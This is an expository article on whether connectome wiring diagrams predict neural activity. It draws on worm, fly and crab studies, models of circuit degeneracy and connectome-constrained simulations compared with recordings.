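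The model's predictions correlated with individual neurons' responses 92% as strongly as responses in one group of worms correlated with those in another. If the correlation between the groups were 0.50, for example, the correlation between the model and the worms would be about 0.46. The model also predicted how neurons responded to others with which they shared no synapse, by passing signals along several steps.

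When the researchers shuffled the connectome but kept the same number of connections, the model did much worse. Adding connections that the connectome lacked did not improve the model.

This result is compatible with the poor match that Randi and colleagues found, partly because the two studies used the wiring differently. The main simulation in 2023 had to infer connection strengths from synapse counts and signs from gene activity, whereas the later one fitted both to the worms' responses. An anatomical map can show which connections exist without showing how much signal each one carries.

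Fitting can't be the whole explanation, because Randi and colleagues also tried it, under simplifying assumptions, and the match stayed poor. The scoring also differed. They measured how far their predictions were from perfect, while the 92% is relative to how consistently worms respond. It therefore allows for differences between worms in their responses to the same stimulus, which no single model could fully predict.

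The later result also doesn't rule out peptide signals. In a model with thousands of adjustable strengths, a chain of synapses may reproduce the effect of a signal that travelled through fluid. RID's effect on its three target types shrank or vanished when a mutation disrupted peptide release, and a good fit in normal worms doesn't account for that. In The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Creamer says that wireless signalling may not account for most communication in the worm, but "for any individual connection it may be very important". He adds that differences between animals could hide some of it.

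The safest reading is that the wiring strongly limits how signals can spread, but nobody can work out from the wiring how they actually do. Even broad summaries of the wiring and signaling networks can differ. *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2025) lists the highly connected neurons that form a tightly linked core in each network. Only one left-right pair, AVEL and AVER, is on both lists. So a neuron with many synaptic partners may not be especially influential.

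### Nine versions of the fly's compass

Maps also contain errors in the wiring itself. In the female fly's brain, Dorkenwald and colleagues could attach 93.7% of the sending sides of detected synapses to a proofread neuron, but only 44.7% of the receiving sides. Most of the unattached receiving sides are on tiny twigs that nobody has joined to a cell, so missing synapses are a bigger problem than false ones.

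*Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) investigates how much such errors matter for one circuit. The fly's compass holds a bump of activity that follows the direction the fly is heading. Yad and Nabila extracted this circuit, of 409 to 434 neurons, from maps of four flies. They made five more versions in which the fly stayed the same and only one step of the mapping changed, such as the program that detects synapses.

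To compare two versions, they took each pathway from one family of neurons to another and worked out how its synapses were spread around the compass, in eight bins of 45 degrees. The distance between the versions was:

d = sum of [w × ½ × total absolute difference between the spreads] / sum of w

Here w is the pathway's average share of the receiving neurons' input. Suppose a pathway has half its synapses in each of two bins in one version, and 60% and 40% in the other. The differences in the two bins add up to 0.2, and the pathway's distance is half of that, 0.1. The distance ranges from 0 for identical versions to 1 for versions with no overlap.

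| What changed | Distance |
|---|---|
| Filtering of weak connections, same fly | 0.022 to 0.038 |
| Synapse detector, same fly | 0.084 to 0.090 |
| Proofreading, same male fly | 0.000 |
| Proofreading, same female fly (BANC) | 0.104 |
| Fly | 0.108 to 0.212 |

Changing the detector altered the measured wiring by about 80% as much as the smallest difference between two flies. On three other measures of distance, the figure ranged from 56% to 115%. Later proofreading made no difference in the male because people had already finished proofreading this circuit by the earlier release.

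These results show that a researcher who finds a difference between two connectomes can't assume it is biological. They don't show how much flies themselves differ, because most of the comparisons between flies also involve different imaging and software. The detector result comes from only one fly, and one of the two detectors was the older program that supplied Dorkenwald and colleagues' synapses.

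Yad and Nabila then trained simulated networks on the wiring of each fly. A network received a cue for a heading and had to remember the heading after the cue disappeared. Training could adjust gains, which multiply the effect of a neuron or a whole cell type on the others, but could not add connections. The successful networks were off by 0.3 to 1.6 degrees after 40 time steps, whereas guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees.

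The networks worked as near-perfect ring attractors, which can hold a bump of activity at any point on a ring. But when Yad and Nabila raised or lowered all the weights by 1%, the errors rose to between 10 and 28 degrees in the networks they tested, two for each fly. In these networks, a small change to the weights could make the bump drift or vanish, because a network has to reproduce its activity almost exactly at every step to hold a memory without input. A pattern that keeps 99% of its strength at each step has 67% left after 40 steps, and one that grows by 1% reaches 149%.

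Unsurprisingly, the trained settings failed on other wiring. When Yad and Nabila moved them to another fly's connectome, the median errors were 82 to 92 degrees, about as bad as guessing. Networks trained on the male fly also did badly on a version of the same fly's connectome that restored some weak connections, with errors of 13 to 74 degrees, although the two versions were only 0.022 apart.

Adding random disturbances during training made the networks more robust but less precise. With medium noise, the median error on a network's own wiring rose from 0.6 to 11.7 degrees, while the error after lowering all the weights by 5% fell from 67 to 25 degrees.

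Yad and Nabila moved these sturdier networks to other versions of the wiring, then refitted about 30 gains, one for each cell type, and kept everything else fixed.

| Difference in wiring | Median error before refitting | Median error after refitting | Share below 30 degrees after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, same fly | 45° | 8° | 92% |
| Synapse detector, same fly | 83° | 61° | 33% |
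| Fly | 88° | 57° | 21% |

Refitting repaired most of the damage from filtering, but not from a new detector or a new fly. The errors after refitting were larger when the wirings differed more, and changing the detector did about as much harm as changing the fly when the difference in wiring was the same.

Real flies keep a sense of direction despite differences in their wiring, so the fragility is a property of the trained models. It may partly reflect the task, which rewarded near-perfect memory. In recordings from 15 flies, the compass strayed from the fly's true heading much more in darkness than when the fly could see a bright cue, which suggests that the real circuit drifts and vision corrects it. The models also received no turning signals, and other kinds of network might be less fragile.

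Yad and Nabila recommend that modellers report which map, release, synapse detector and threshold they used. They also suggest two easy tests before anyone draws conclusions about the brain from a trained model: changing all the weights by 1%, and trying the model on a second reconstruction of the circuit, preferably from the same animal.

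## Why one wiring diagram permits many behaviours

Some of Yad and Nabila's compass models lost their heading when all the weights changed by 1%. A single neuron that excites itself is enough to explain how such a small change can matter and how the same wiring can produce quite different behaviour.

### A neuron that excites itself

The neuron follows this equation:

τ dx/dt = −x + gwx + I

Here x is the neuron's activity, dx/dt is its rate of change, and I is external input. The weight w describes the neuron's synapses onto itself, which a mapper could count. The gain g sets how strongly the neuron's activity acts through those synapses, and a connectome does not record it. The time constant τ is 20 milliseconds.

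The term −x reduces the activity and gwx increases it. After the input stops, they sum to −(1 − gw)x, so the activity falls to 37% of its starting value in a time τ/(1 − gw), called the effective time constant. Miller and Cannon (2018), in *Combined mechanisms of neural firing rate homeostasis*, derive the same formula for a neuron with excitatory feedback.

Suppose the neuron starts at zero and receives an input of 1 for 200 milliseconds. In this table, w stays fixed and only the gain changes.

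| gw | Effective time constant | Activity when the input stops | Activity one second later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 ms | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.99 | 2 s | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| 0.9999 | 200 s | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 1.1 | none, because activity grows | 17.2 | 2,550 |

At 0.5 the neuron follows its current input, and the effect of that input fades almost at once. At 0.99 it keeps a running total of recent input, so it could serve as a short-term memory. At 1.1 its activity keeps growing until something outside the equation stops it, such as the neuron's maximum firing rate. The wiring is the same in all three cases, but "this neuron adds up its inputs over time" is a reasonable description at 0.99 and false at 0.5.

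In the third row, gw is only 1% higher than in the second (0.9999 instead of 0.99), but 1 − gw shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0001, so the memory lasts 200 seconds instead of 2. Another 1% increase would make the activity run away. To predict this neuron's memory, a modeller would need to know both w and g to much better than 1%, but the program that found synapses in the mouse cortex missed 11% of the real ones.

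Some real circuits seem to face this problem. One keeps its neurons firing at a steady rate to hold the eyes in position after they move. According to *Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, models of this circuit are stable enough only if their weights are within 1% of the ideal values.

Animals can hold their eyes still, so they must either tune their circuits very precisely or use a less delicate mechanism. *An oscillatory mechanism for multi-level storage in short-term memory* (Champion, Gozel and colleagues, 2023) suggests one such mechanism. The researchers gave a simulated self-exciting neuron an extra input that rose and fell regularly. The neuron then fired a whole number of spikes in each cycle, and any error too small to add or remove a spike died away before the next cycle began. Changing the feedback by 5% made the memory fade or grow uncontrollably in an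 ordinary model, but had almost no effect in this one. However, the neuron could hold only certain levels of activity. A map of the neuron's synapses onto itself would look the same in both models.

### The crab's stomach

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of neurons that moves the stomach in crabs and lobsters. It has about 27 neurons in the crab *Cancer borealis*. Researchers worked out how they connect decades ago, mainly by recording from the neurons. The ganglion produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm runs all the time, while the gastric mill rhythm comes and goes.

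The pyloric rhythm starts with a burst of spikes from a group of pacemaker neurons, one called AB and two called PD. The burst inhibits two other types of neuron, LP and PY. When the inhibition wears off, these neurons rebound and fire their own bursts, first LP and then PY, before the pacemakers start again.

Recordings alone were not enough to establish even this small diagram. In *Understanding Brains*, Marder (2015) recalls that she and Judith Eisen realised, "to our horror", that nine possible circuits linking AB, PD and LP fitted their recordings from a lobster. They found the right one by using light to kill neurons, singly and in pairs. LP inhibited PD, and the effect reached AB through an electrical synapse, which made LP seem to inhibit AB directly. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the available data single out one model or fit several equally well.

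The right diagram is still not enough to predict what the ganglion will do, because neuromodulators can change every neuron and synapse in it. Some synapses have no effect until a neuromodulator strengthens them. The same neuron can fire steadily under one mixture of neuromodulators and in bursts under another. Neuromodulators can also start or stop a rhythm, change its speed, or change the order in which the neurons fire. Many neurons switch between the pyloric and gastric mill rhythms, so it is hard to say where one circuit ends and the other begins.

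An experiment on living cells isolates the effect of these hidden quantities. Researchers used a computer to create inhibitory synapses between two neurons from the ganglion that do not normally connect. The computer measured each cell's voltage and injected the current that a synapse would have produced. The two neurons began to fire in alternation. The diagram remained two cells inhibiting each other, but the length of each cycle changed greatly when the researchers changed either the strength of the artificial synapses or one of the currents that flow through a neuron's own membrane.

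### Twenty million model circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured how much freedom these quantities leave by simulating the pyloric circuit with many different settings. They reduced it to three model neurons, treating AB and PD as one cell and all the PY neurons as another, with seven synapses between them. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to take almost complete control of the receiving cell, which gave 135,000 combinations. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their numbers of the channels that let currents through a cell's membrane. Combining all 150 sets of neurons with every set of synapse strengths gave 20,250,000 circuits.

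A simulated circuit counted as working if its rhythm was close to those recorded from 99 lobsters. Each of 15 features, such as the length of bursts and the gaps between them, had to fall within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average.

| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |
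| All 15 features within 10% of one chosen rhythm of medium speed | 633 | 0.003% |

The 452,516 successful circuits included every combination of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could take any strength the researchers tried. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than the second-weakest non-zero setting in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, and it is weak in real animals too. Even among the 633 circuits with nearly identical rhythms, most synapses ranged from the weakest setting to the strongest.

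This is an example of degeneracy, in which different sets of parameters or mechanisms produce the same behaviour. The amount of degeneracy depends on how closely behaviours must match to count as the same. A researcher who requires only that bursts come in the right order will accept about 6,000 times as many circuits as one who requires every feature to match to within 10%.

The simulations also produced the opposite result, in which circuits with identical synapses behaved differently. Prinz and colleagues show five such circuits, which differ only in their neurons. One had the normal rhythm, another fired its bursts in the wrong order, and in a third, LP fired continuously while the other cells stayed silent. A perfect wiring diagram that included every synaptic strength would not have distinguished these circuits.

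The percentages depend on which synapse strengths the researchers tried, and the model neurons had already passed tests for behaving like real ones in isolation, so the percentages should not be taken as estimates for real lobsters. Some of the circuits also had slightly different wiring, because a synapse of strength zero is a missing synapse.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether real circuits vary as much as the simulated ones, and whether a database of models can answer this. An animal might keep its parameters within a narrow range even though other values would work. Prinz and colleagues could point to measurements in which a given current in the same identified neuron was several times larger in one animal than in another. They also acknowledged that a real circuit has to work under many neuromodulators, which might rule out some of their solutions.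 In later simulations, the circuits that also responded correctly to dopamine still differed widely in some parameters.

Some parameters matter more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* started from 100 different versions of the pyloric model that gave similar rhythms, and found that the rhythm withstood changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own channels. If this holds for other circuits, it is a problem for anyone working from a connectome alone, because a connectome reveals even less about the channels than about the strength of synapses.

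### Several circuits in one map

In the worm, the connections that matter can be hard to pick out. Its tail has a pair of touch-sensitive neurons called PLM, which form 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron. Laser experiments found that only one of those classes is essential for escaping a touch on the tail, and PLM connects to it by just two electrical synapses and two chemical ones. For touches to the head, the essential link consists of two synapses out of 58. Choosing neurons by the largest synapse counts would have led researchers to the wrong ones. By 2013, researchers knew a function for more than 60% of the worm's neuron types, but did not know what most of its connections did.

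A single neuron can also belong to circuits with opposite effects. ADL, a sensory neuron, responds to a chemical that other worms give off. Its chemical synapses make the worm avoid the source, while its electrical synapses encourage the worm to join the group. A neuropeptide receptor can silence the cell at the other end of the electrical synapses, which shuts down the joining circuit but leaves the avoidance circuit working. The wiring diagram includes both circuits, so studying it more closely would not reveal which behaviour a given worm will show.

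The mammalian retina changes in a similar way every morning. Around dawn, some of its cells release dopamine, which closes electrical synapses along the pathway from the rods, the cells that sense dim light. This makes the retina less sensitive but sharpens vision, without changing the wiring that a connectome would record.

Switching between behaviours is harder to explain when the neurons are degenerate, because neurons whose membrane channels differ may behave alike in isolation but respond differently to the same neuromodulator. In *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026) simulated a circuit that controls a four-legged animal's steps. They generated 200 versions whose membrane channels differed by up to a factor of five. A fixed dose of neuromodulator would have been unreliable, so they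 adjusted the dose to the state of each neuron. All 200 versions then switched from a gallop to a trot with their connections unchanged.

The wiring still limited what these networks could do. With only one controlling neuron per gait, a mathematical argument from the circuit's symmetry ruled out a gallop, and the simulations produced no stable gait at all. Two controlling neurons per gait made both gaits possible. Researchers can therefore sometimes use a wiring map to rule out a behaviour, even when they cannot predict from it which of the remaining behaviours will occur.

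### A teacher and a student

A few recordings may remove much of this ambiguity. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied pairs of simulated networks. One, the teacher, stands for a brain. The other, the student, has the teacher's exact wiring but not its physiological parameters, such as each neuron's gain and baseline. The researchers adjusted the student's parameters until it matched the teacher in some respect, then checked whether the rest of its activity matched too. Nobody can run this test on a real brain, because most of the correct answers are unknown.

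*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that a student network with the same wiring as its teacher often performed the same task with different internal activity. When the student was instead fitted to recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it could also predict the activity of the neurons left out.

An invented network of three neurons makes the reason easier to see. Each neuron follows the equation for the single neuron above, but receives input from all three. Every connection onto neuron 1 has a weight of 0.1, every connection onto neuron 2 has 0.2, and every connection onto neuron 3 has 0.3. All three receive the same signals in these proportions, so their activities soon settle into the ratio 1:2:3 and fade together. The network then behaves like the single neuron, with gw replaced by a total:

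G = 0.1g₁ + 0.2g₂ + 0.3g₃

Suppose the teacher's gains are 1, 1.45 and 2. Then G is 0.99, and the activity fades with a time constant of 2 seconds. If the task is to remember an input by keeping the activity's time constant at one second or more, a student will pass with any G from 0.98 up to 1. One successful student might have a time constant of one second and another 200 seconds.

Now suppose an experimenter records neuron 1 and finds a time constant of 2 seconds, so G must be 0.99. Given the wiring, neurons 2 and 3 are two and three times as active as neuron 1, so one recording is enough to predict the activity of all three. Without knowing the wiring, the experimenter could not work out from this recording what the other two neurons were doing.

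The same reasoning applies to 300 neurons whose activity rises and falls together. There are 300 unknown gains, but the recording still needs to fix only one total. If the activity combined several independent patterns, there would be more totals to fix, and the experimenter would generally need to record more neurons. The number of recordings that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar needed therefore depended on the number of independent patterns, called the dimensionality of the activity, and not on the size of the network. Their networks were more complicated than this example, and included two based on fly connectomes, one for movement in the larva and one for the adult's sense of direction.

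The recording does not determine the three gains. A student with gains of 3, 1.95 and 1 also has a total of 0.99, so it would reproduce the teacher's activity perfectly. But silencing neuron 3 in both networks would reduce the teacher's time constant to 33 milliseconds and the student's to 65. A model can therefore predict the activity of every neuron in a circuit and still be wrong about the effect of interfering with the circuit.

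### How much a connectome helps

There is some evidence that activity in real animals is simple enough for this approach. *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands* simulated the overall activity of the worm's brain from recordings of only 15 neurons, without using the connectome. Its predictions were accurate even for worms with as few as eight neurons that could be matched to the model. But only some neurons were informative, and the paper warns that researchers may first have to divide larger nervous systems into loosely connected parts. The choice of neurons also matters in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory, which they can use to rank which neurons to record next.

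The theory also assumes that the student has a perfect map and the right kind of equations. A model of a real brain has neither, since its map will be missing synapses and its equations may leave out neuropeptides. Randi and colleagues' poor results in the worm suggest how badly such a model can fail, although the later model by Creamer and colleagues is more encouraging.

According to *Connectomes*, a review, neuroscientists widely regard a connectome as necessary but not sufficient for understanding function. Some see it as only a weak constraint, and others as the proper starting point for simulating a brain. Marder argues that a connectome lets researchers form hypotheses about how a circuit might work, but that they still have to find out how it does work. The crab and lobster work strongly supports this view. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's results are consistent with it, because their student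 needed recordings as well as the map. But their results also suggest that "only a weak constraint" is too pessimistic, because the same recordings did little to help the student predict the other neurons when it lacked the map.

How much wiring alone can predict also depends on the property being predicted. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* gave simulated networks the fly's measured wiring and random physiological parameters. These networks correctly predicted whether cells respond more strongly to light or dark, but did poorly at predicting which cells respond more strongly to a particular direction of motion.

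One practical response to degeneracy is to look for all the models that fit. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* describes a method that takes a neuron's spike times and returns a population of models, whose channel conductances often differ several-fold. Researchers can be more confident in a prediction that all the models make, and where the models disagree, they can look for an experiment to decide between them. *FlyHack* (2026) tested explanations of how a model of the fly's visual system works, and similarly concludes that the connectome made the competing explanations specific enough to test against each other but did not single out one mechanism.

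## Building a model from the map and comparing it with recordings

A connectome leaves out most of the physiological parameters that affect neural activity. To predict activity from the fruit fly's connectome, researchers have reasoned from the wiring without using any numbers, given every neuron the same parameter values, or trained a network on a task to find values that worked. Each approach has produced correct predictions about real neurons, but recordings published in 2025 suggest that some properties are much easier to predict than others.

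### Reading the diagram by hand

In the 2012 debate, Sebastian Seung argued that the way to understand the brain was to trace its connections. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) tried this on the fly's optic lobe, where researchers had recorded from fewer than 20% of the more than 200 cell types. Earlier studies had mostly used wiring to explain functions that recordings had already revealed. Predicting a function before recording it is harder, because nobody can adjust their reading of the diagram to fit a known answer.

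Seung began with Dm3 cells, which scientists discovered in 1970 but had never recorded from. Their strongest input comes from Tm1 cells. Each facet of the eye has one Tm1 cell, which responds to a spot about one facet wide. Seung could therefore plot a Dm3 cell's incoming Tm1 synapses on a grid of facets and treat the plot as a picture of the cell's receptive field. The plots were stripes, typically about four times as long as wide. Dm3 cells come in three types, and each type's stripes lay along a different axis of the grid. Seung predicted that each type would respond best to dark shapes oriented along its stripes.

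The three types also inhibit one another, and each inhibits a type of TmY cell whose stripes run roughly at right angles to its own. A vertical line would therefore inhibit cells that prefer horizontal lines, which could make the circuit more selective for orientation. Theorists had proposed the same arrangement for the mammalian visual cortex more than 50 years earlier. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* found the same connections between Dm3 and TmY cells in another fly.

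This method assumes that a Dm3 cell adds up its inputs from Tm1. Seung needed a stronger assumption to predict how stimuli outside the receptive field would affect the cell, because those signals first pass through another neuron. He scored each two-step route by multiplying the shares of input supplied at each step. If Tm1 supplied 20% of cell B's input and B supplied 10% of cell C's, the route would score 2%. Seung calls this a conceptual leap, because a route with many synapses may carry little signal.

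According to *Connectomes*, researchers first noticed a cell type called LT52 in the fly map. By tracing its inputs, they predicted that it receives signals from sensors in the front legs and visual signals from a cell called LC10. Recordings showed that it responds to the fly's own movements, and more strongly than to the visual stimuli they tried. The map had shown both routes but not which would have the larger effect. LT52 also seems to inhibit LC10, so the researchers concluded that it stops the fly from steering towards its own leg while grooming.

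### Giving every neuron the same properties

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain as if they differed only in their connections and transmitters. Each neuron follows two equations:

dv/dt = (v_rest + g − v) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here v is the neuron's voltage, which rests at −52 millivolts, and g is the input it is receiving. A neuron spikes when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, and its voltage then returns to rest. Each spike raises g in the receiving neurons by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the sender is excitatory, and lowers it by the same amount if the sender is inhibitory. A single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. If the sender kept firing 100 times a second, its effects would build up and about 50 synapses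 would be enough.

The researchers took all the numbers except 0.275 from earlier work and did not train the model. They made selected sensory neurons fire and checked which other neurons became active. For example, when they activated neurons that detect sugar, the signal reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

They then tested 106 cell types from the brain's feeding region. In the model, they made each type fire 50 times a second and checked whether MN9 responded. In living flies, they switched on the same type with light and watched whether the fly raised the part of its proboscis that MN9 lifts.

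| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| **Model predicted extension** | 10 | 1 |
| **Model predicted no extension** | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but answering "no" every time would have been right about 92 of them, or 87%. A more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that worked in flies, with only one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, 91% agreed with their experiments. Excluding this screen, 84% did.

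Some other predictions were more surprising. Earlier work had suggested that sensory neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, activating these neurons inhibited MN9, but not enough to block the response to strong sugar, whereas activating neurons that detect bitter tastes did block it. Experiments in flies confirmed both the inhibition and this difference.

The model also did better than synapse counts alone at predicting activity in a circuit that makes flies clean their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to a cell called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group activated aBN1 strongly, and recordings from flies showed the same. Three inhibitory neurons seem to explain the difference, because the second group excites them and they connect to aBN1. Removing them from the simulation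 let the second group activate aBN1, but Shiu and colleagues had not yet tried this in flies.

The model's errors mostly came from its assumptions. Activating the cell type Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it did nothing in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory and seems to work by silencing a second inhibitory cell, which lets a third cell fire. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom had nothing to silence. Another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in flies but not in the model. When Shiu and colleagues disrupted a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, so its influence may not depend on ordinary synapses.

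Simulations can also help researchers look for a circuit that nobody has found. Many animals can walk without input from the brain, which suggests that their nerve cords contain a central pattern generator (CPG), a circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input. The circuit that moves the crab's stomach is a well-studied example, but researchers had not identified one for walking in any animal. John Tuthill complained in The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* that in textbooks "people just draw a circle and write CPG in it".

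Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025), from Tuthill's team, simulated the wiring of the fly's nerve cord in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*. They activated neurons that carry signals down from the brain to see which would produce rhythmic activity, and traced the rhythm to a network of three neurons. This is a much more specific proposal than a circle in a textbook. But as with the simulated lobster circuits, the simulation shows only that the wiring can produce a rhythm with suitable parameters. Experiments on those three neurons in walking flies would be needed to show that the wiring produces the rhythm in the animal.

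### Training a network to see motion

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues trained the missing parameters rather than assuming that all neurons were alike. They reasoned that a circuit that evolved to detect motion should have parameters that make it good at detecting motion. Training produced a family of 50 models called flyvis.

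They first combined partial maps of the optic lobe into a wiring diagram for 64 cell types. The optic lobe consists of repeated columns, one for each facet of the eye, so they assumed that every column had the same wiring and copied it across 721 columns. This gave 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They used gene activity to infer whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory.

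The model neurons follow the simple network rule from the first section, in the version that includes time constants. All neurons of one type share a baseline and a time constant, and every connection between the same two types has the same strength per synapse. The model treats one very large cell, CT1, as two separate parts, so it has 65 baselines, 65 time constants and 604 synapse strengths, or 734 unknowns in all. Without the connectome, there would have been well over a million unknowns.

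Lappalainen and colleagues then fed clips from the animated film *Sintel* to the model's light-sensing cells, and the signals spread through the network. A second, smaller network, called a decoder, used the resulting activity to estimate how each part of the image was moving. Training adjusted the 734 parameters, along with the decoder's own, to reduce the difference between this estimate and the true motion. The decoder received only one instant of activity at a time. Detecting motion requires comparing one moment with another, so the fly network had to make that comparison.

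The researchers trained 50 networks this way and got 50 different sets of parameters. They then compared the model neurons with recordings from 26 earlier studies, focusing on the ten networks with the smallest error on the task. They had not used any recordings in the training.

The family's median prediction of whether a cell prefers light or dark was right for all 32 types with a known preference. This is weak evidence that training helped, since the untrained networks also did well on it. The results for direction of motion are better evidence. The trained networks correctly predicted that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, each in a preferred direction, and that the cells feeding them have no preferred direction. They also made some mistakes. For example, in the best group of models, Tm4 responded the wrong way to a small flash of light.

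Lappalainen and colleagues also compared the models' predictions with what local wiring would suggest. A cell needs lopsided input from several columns to prefer a direction. Nineteen cell types had such input, but the models predicted a preferred direction in only 12 of them. The predictions apparently depended on more of the circuit than the connections next to each cell.

They also withheld parts of the map to see which measurements mattered. Networks built using only which cell types connect to which made poor predictions. Adding which individual cells connect was enough to predict that T4 and T5 have a preferred direction, but predicting the right direction also required the number of synapses.

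### Why sparse wiring helps

Most pairs of neurons are not connected, and Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that this partly explained their success. Each missing connection leaves one less strength to guess, so a sparse network should have fewer ways to perform a given task.

To test this, they built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, with 25 for each level of sparsity. They treated each one as a brain and trained a second network with the same wiring on the same task. The activity of matching neurons in the two networks had a typical correlation of 0.85 when the networks had 10% of the possible connections, but only 0.38 when they had 80%. If the second network also received rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every level of sparsity.

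The fly model is between these two cases, because synapse counts give the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types but not their absolute strengths. The test was also easier than modelling a fly, because the second network had the right task. Nobody knows exactly what task the optic lobe evolved to perform, and it does more than detect motion.

### Opposite tuning, almost the same error

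Even with sparse wiring and a well-chosen task, the 50 models differed in how some cells responded. In real flies, T4c cells respond most strongly to upward motion. In the models, the T4c cells' responses to the films fell into three groups.

| T4c's preferred direction | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Up, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Down | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The errors of the first two groups differ by less than 0.4%. The groups prefer opposite directions because of two other cells, Mi4 and Mi9. T4c receives excitation from the centre of its receptive field and inhibition from Mi4 above and Mi9 below. In real flies, Mi4 responds to light and Mi9 to dark. When a bright edge moves down, it reaches Mi4's side first, and the slow inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation from the centre. When the edge moves up, the excitation comes first and the inhibition arrives too late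 to cancel it.

In the second group of models, Mi4 and Mi9 had swapped preferences, so bright edges triggered inhibition from below and T4c preferred downward motion. The task did little to rule this out, probably because the decoder could learn to treat the same cell as a signal for either direction.

A recording from T4c would be enough to choose between the models, and those that agreed with it would also be right about Mi4 and Mi9. But a researcher studying a less familiar circuit may have no such recording. Lappalainen and colleagues suggested using the task error instead, because among the 50 models, those with smaller errors tended to have more realistic direction tuning (a correlation of 0.60).

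*Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* (Karaneen et al., 2026) tested this suggestion by training new families of models under nominally identical conditions. The new models performed the task about equally well, but the group with the smallest error did not reliably have the tuning found in flies. Small changes in the error were enough to reorder the groups. A low task error is therefore a poor reason to believe one explanation of a circuit over another, although the original models did match the recordings.

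### Fitting behaviour after silencing cells

Another way to narrow down the possible models is to fit them to the effects of silencing neurons. Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, did this for male flies courting females. They studied LC cells, a family of cell types that carry visual signals from the optic lobe to the central brain. They silenced 23 of these types, one type per group of males, and recorded how each male chased a female and sang to her.

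Their model has three parts. An image-processing network receives what the male saw over the last 300 milliseconds and passes signals to 23 units, one for each silenced cell type. A third part turns the activity of those units into predictions of the male's movement and song. Before training, nothing makes a unit resemble its cell type. The researchers used a method they call knockout training, in which they set the LC11 unit to zero, for example, whenever the training data came from a male with LC11 silenced. The network could then predict that male's behaviour only if the unit had been doing roughly what LC11 does.

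Cowley and colleagues tested their model on recordings from five of the cell types. They had not used these recordings in training. As with Creamer and colleagues' worm model, the score has to allow for variable responses, so it is divided by the best score a perfect model could get, called the noise ceiling. For example, if 70% of the variation in a recording is repeatable and a model explains 24.5% of the total, its corrected score is 0.245 / 0.70 = 35%. Cowley and colleagues' model scored about 35% on this scale for naturalistic scenes of a moving female.

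That is a good result for a model trained only on behaviour, although it leaves most of the repeatable variation unexplained. The score rose to about 65% when the team used some of the recordings to find the best mixture of all 23 units for each cell type, so the network as a whole contained more of the right information than the matching unit did. The test may also have favoured the model, because the team chose five cell types whose silencing clearly changed courtship. Knockout training can't show what a cell type responds to if silencing it has no visible effect.

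Cowley and colleagues then silenced combinations of units in the model, which would be difficult in real flies. Most units affected several aspects of courtship, and each aspect depended on several units. The model suggests that even the LC types known for helping flies escape approaching objects help a male follow a female, whereas many researchers had thought of each LC type as a separate channel for one visual feature and one behaviour. The connectome is consistent with LC types working together, since about 60% of the cell types that send signals to them connect to at least two of them. But shared inputs are only weak evidence of a shared role in courtship.

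The parts of the model before and after the 23 units do not follow the fly's wiring, so the model can suggest what an LC cell contributes, but not which connections produce its responses.

### An outside test

The recordings used to judge flyvis came from cells that laboratories had already chosen to study. Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, provided a broader test. They made a sparse, random selection of neurons in the optic lobe glow when active and identified each one by its shape. They showed the flies flickering light and random patterns in blue and ultraviolet. The preprint reports 91 cell types and the published abstract reports 43. According to Yongqi Li's summary (2025), they grouped 91 types by their responses and used 43 to compare ways of combining inputs.

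Predictions of orientation tuning did well. According to Li's summary, these included the predictions for the Dm3 and TmY9 cells, so Seung was right about the main property he had predicted from the diagram. *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics* (Currier, 2025) reports that the connectome also predicted which cells prefer a direction of motion and which respond more to ultraviolet or blue light.

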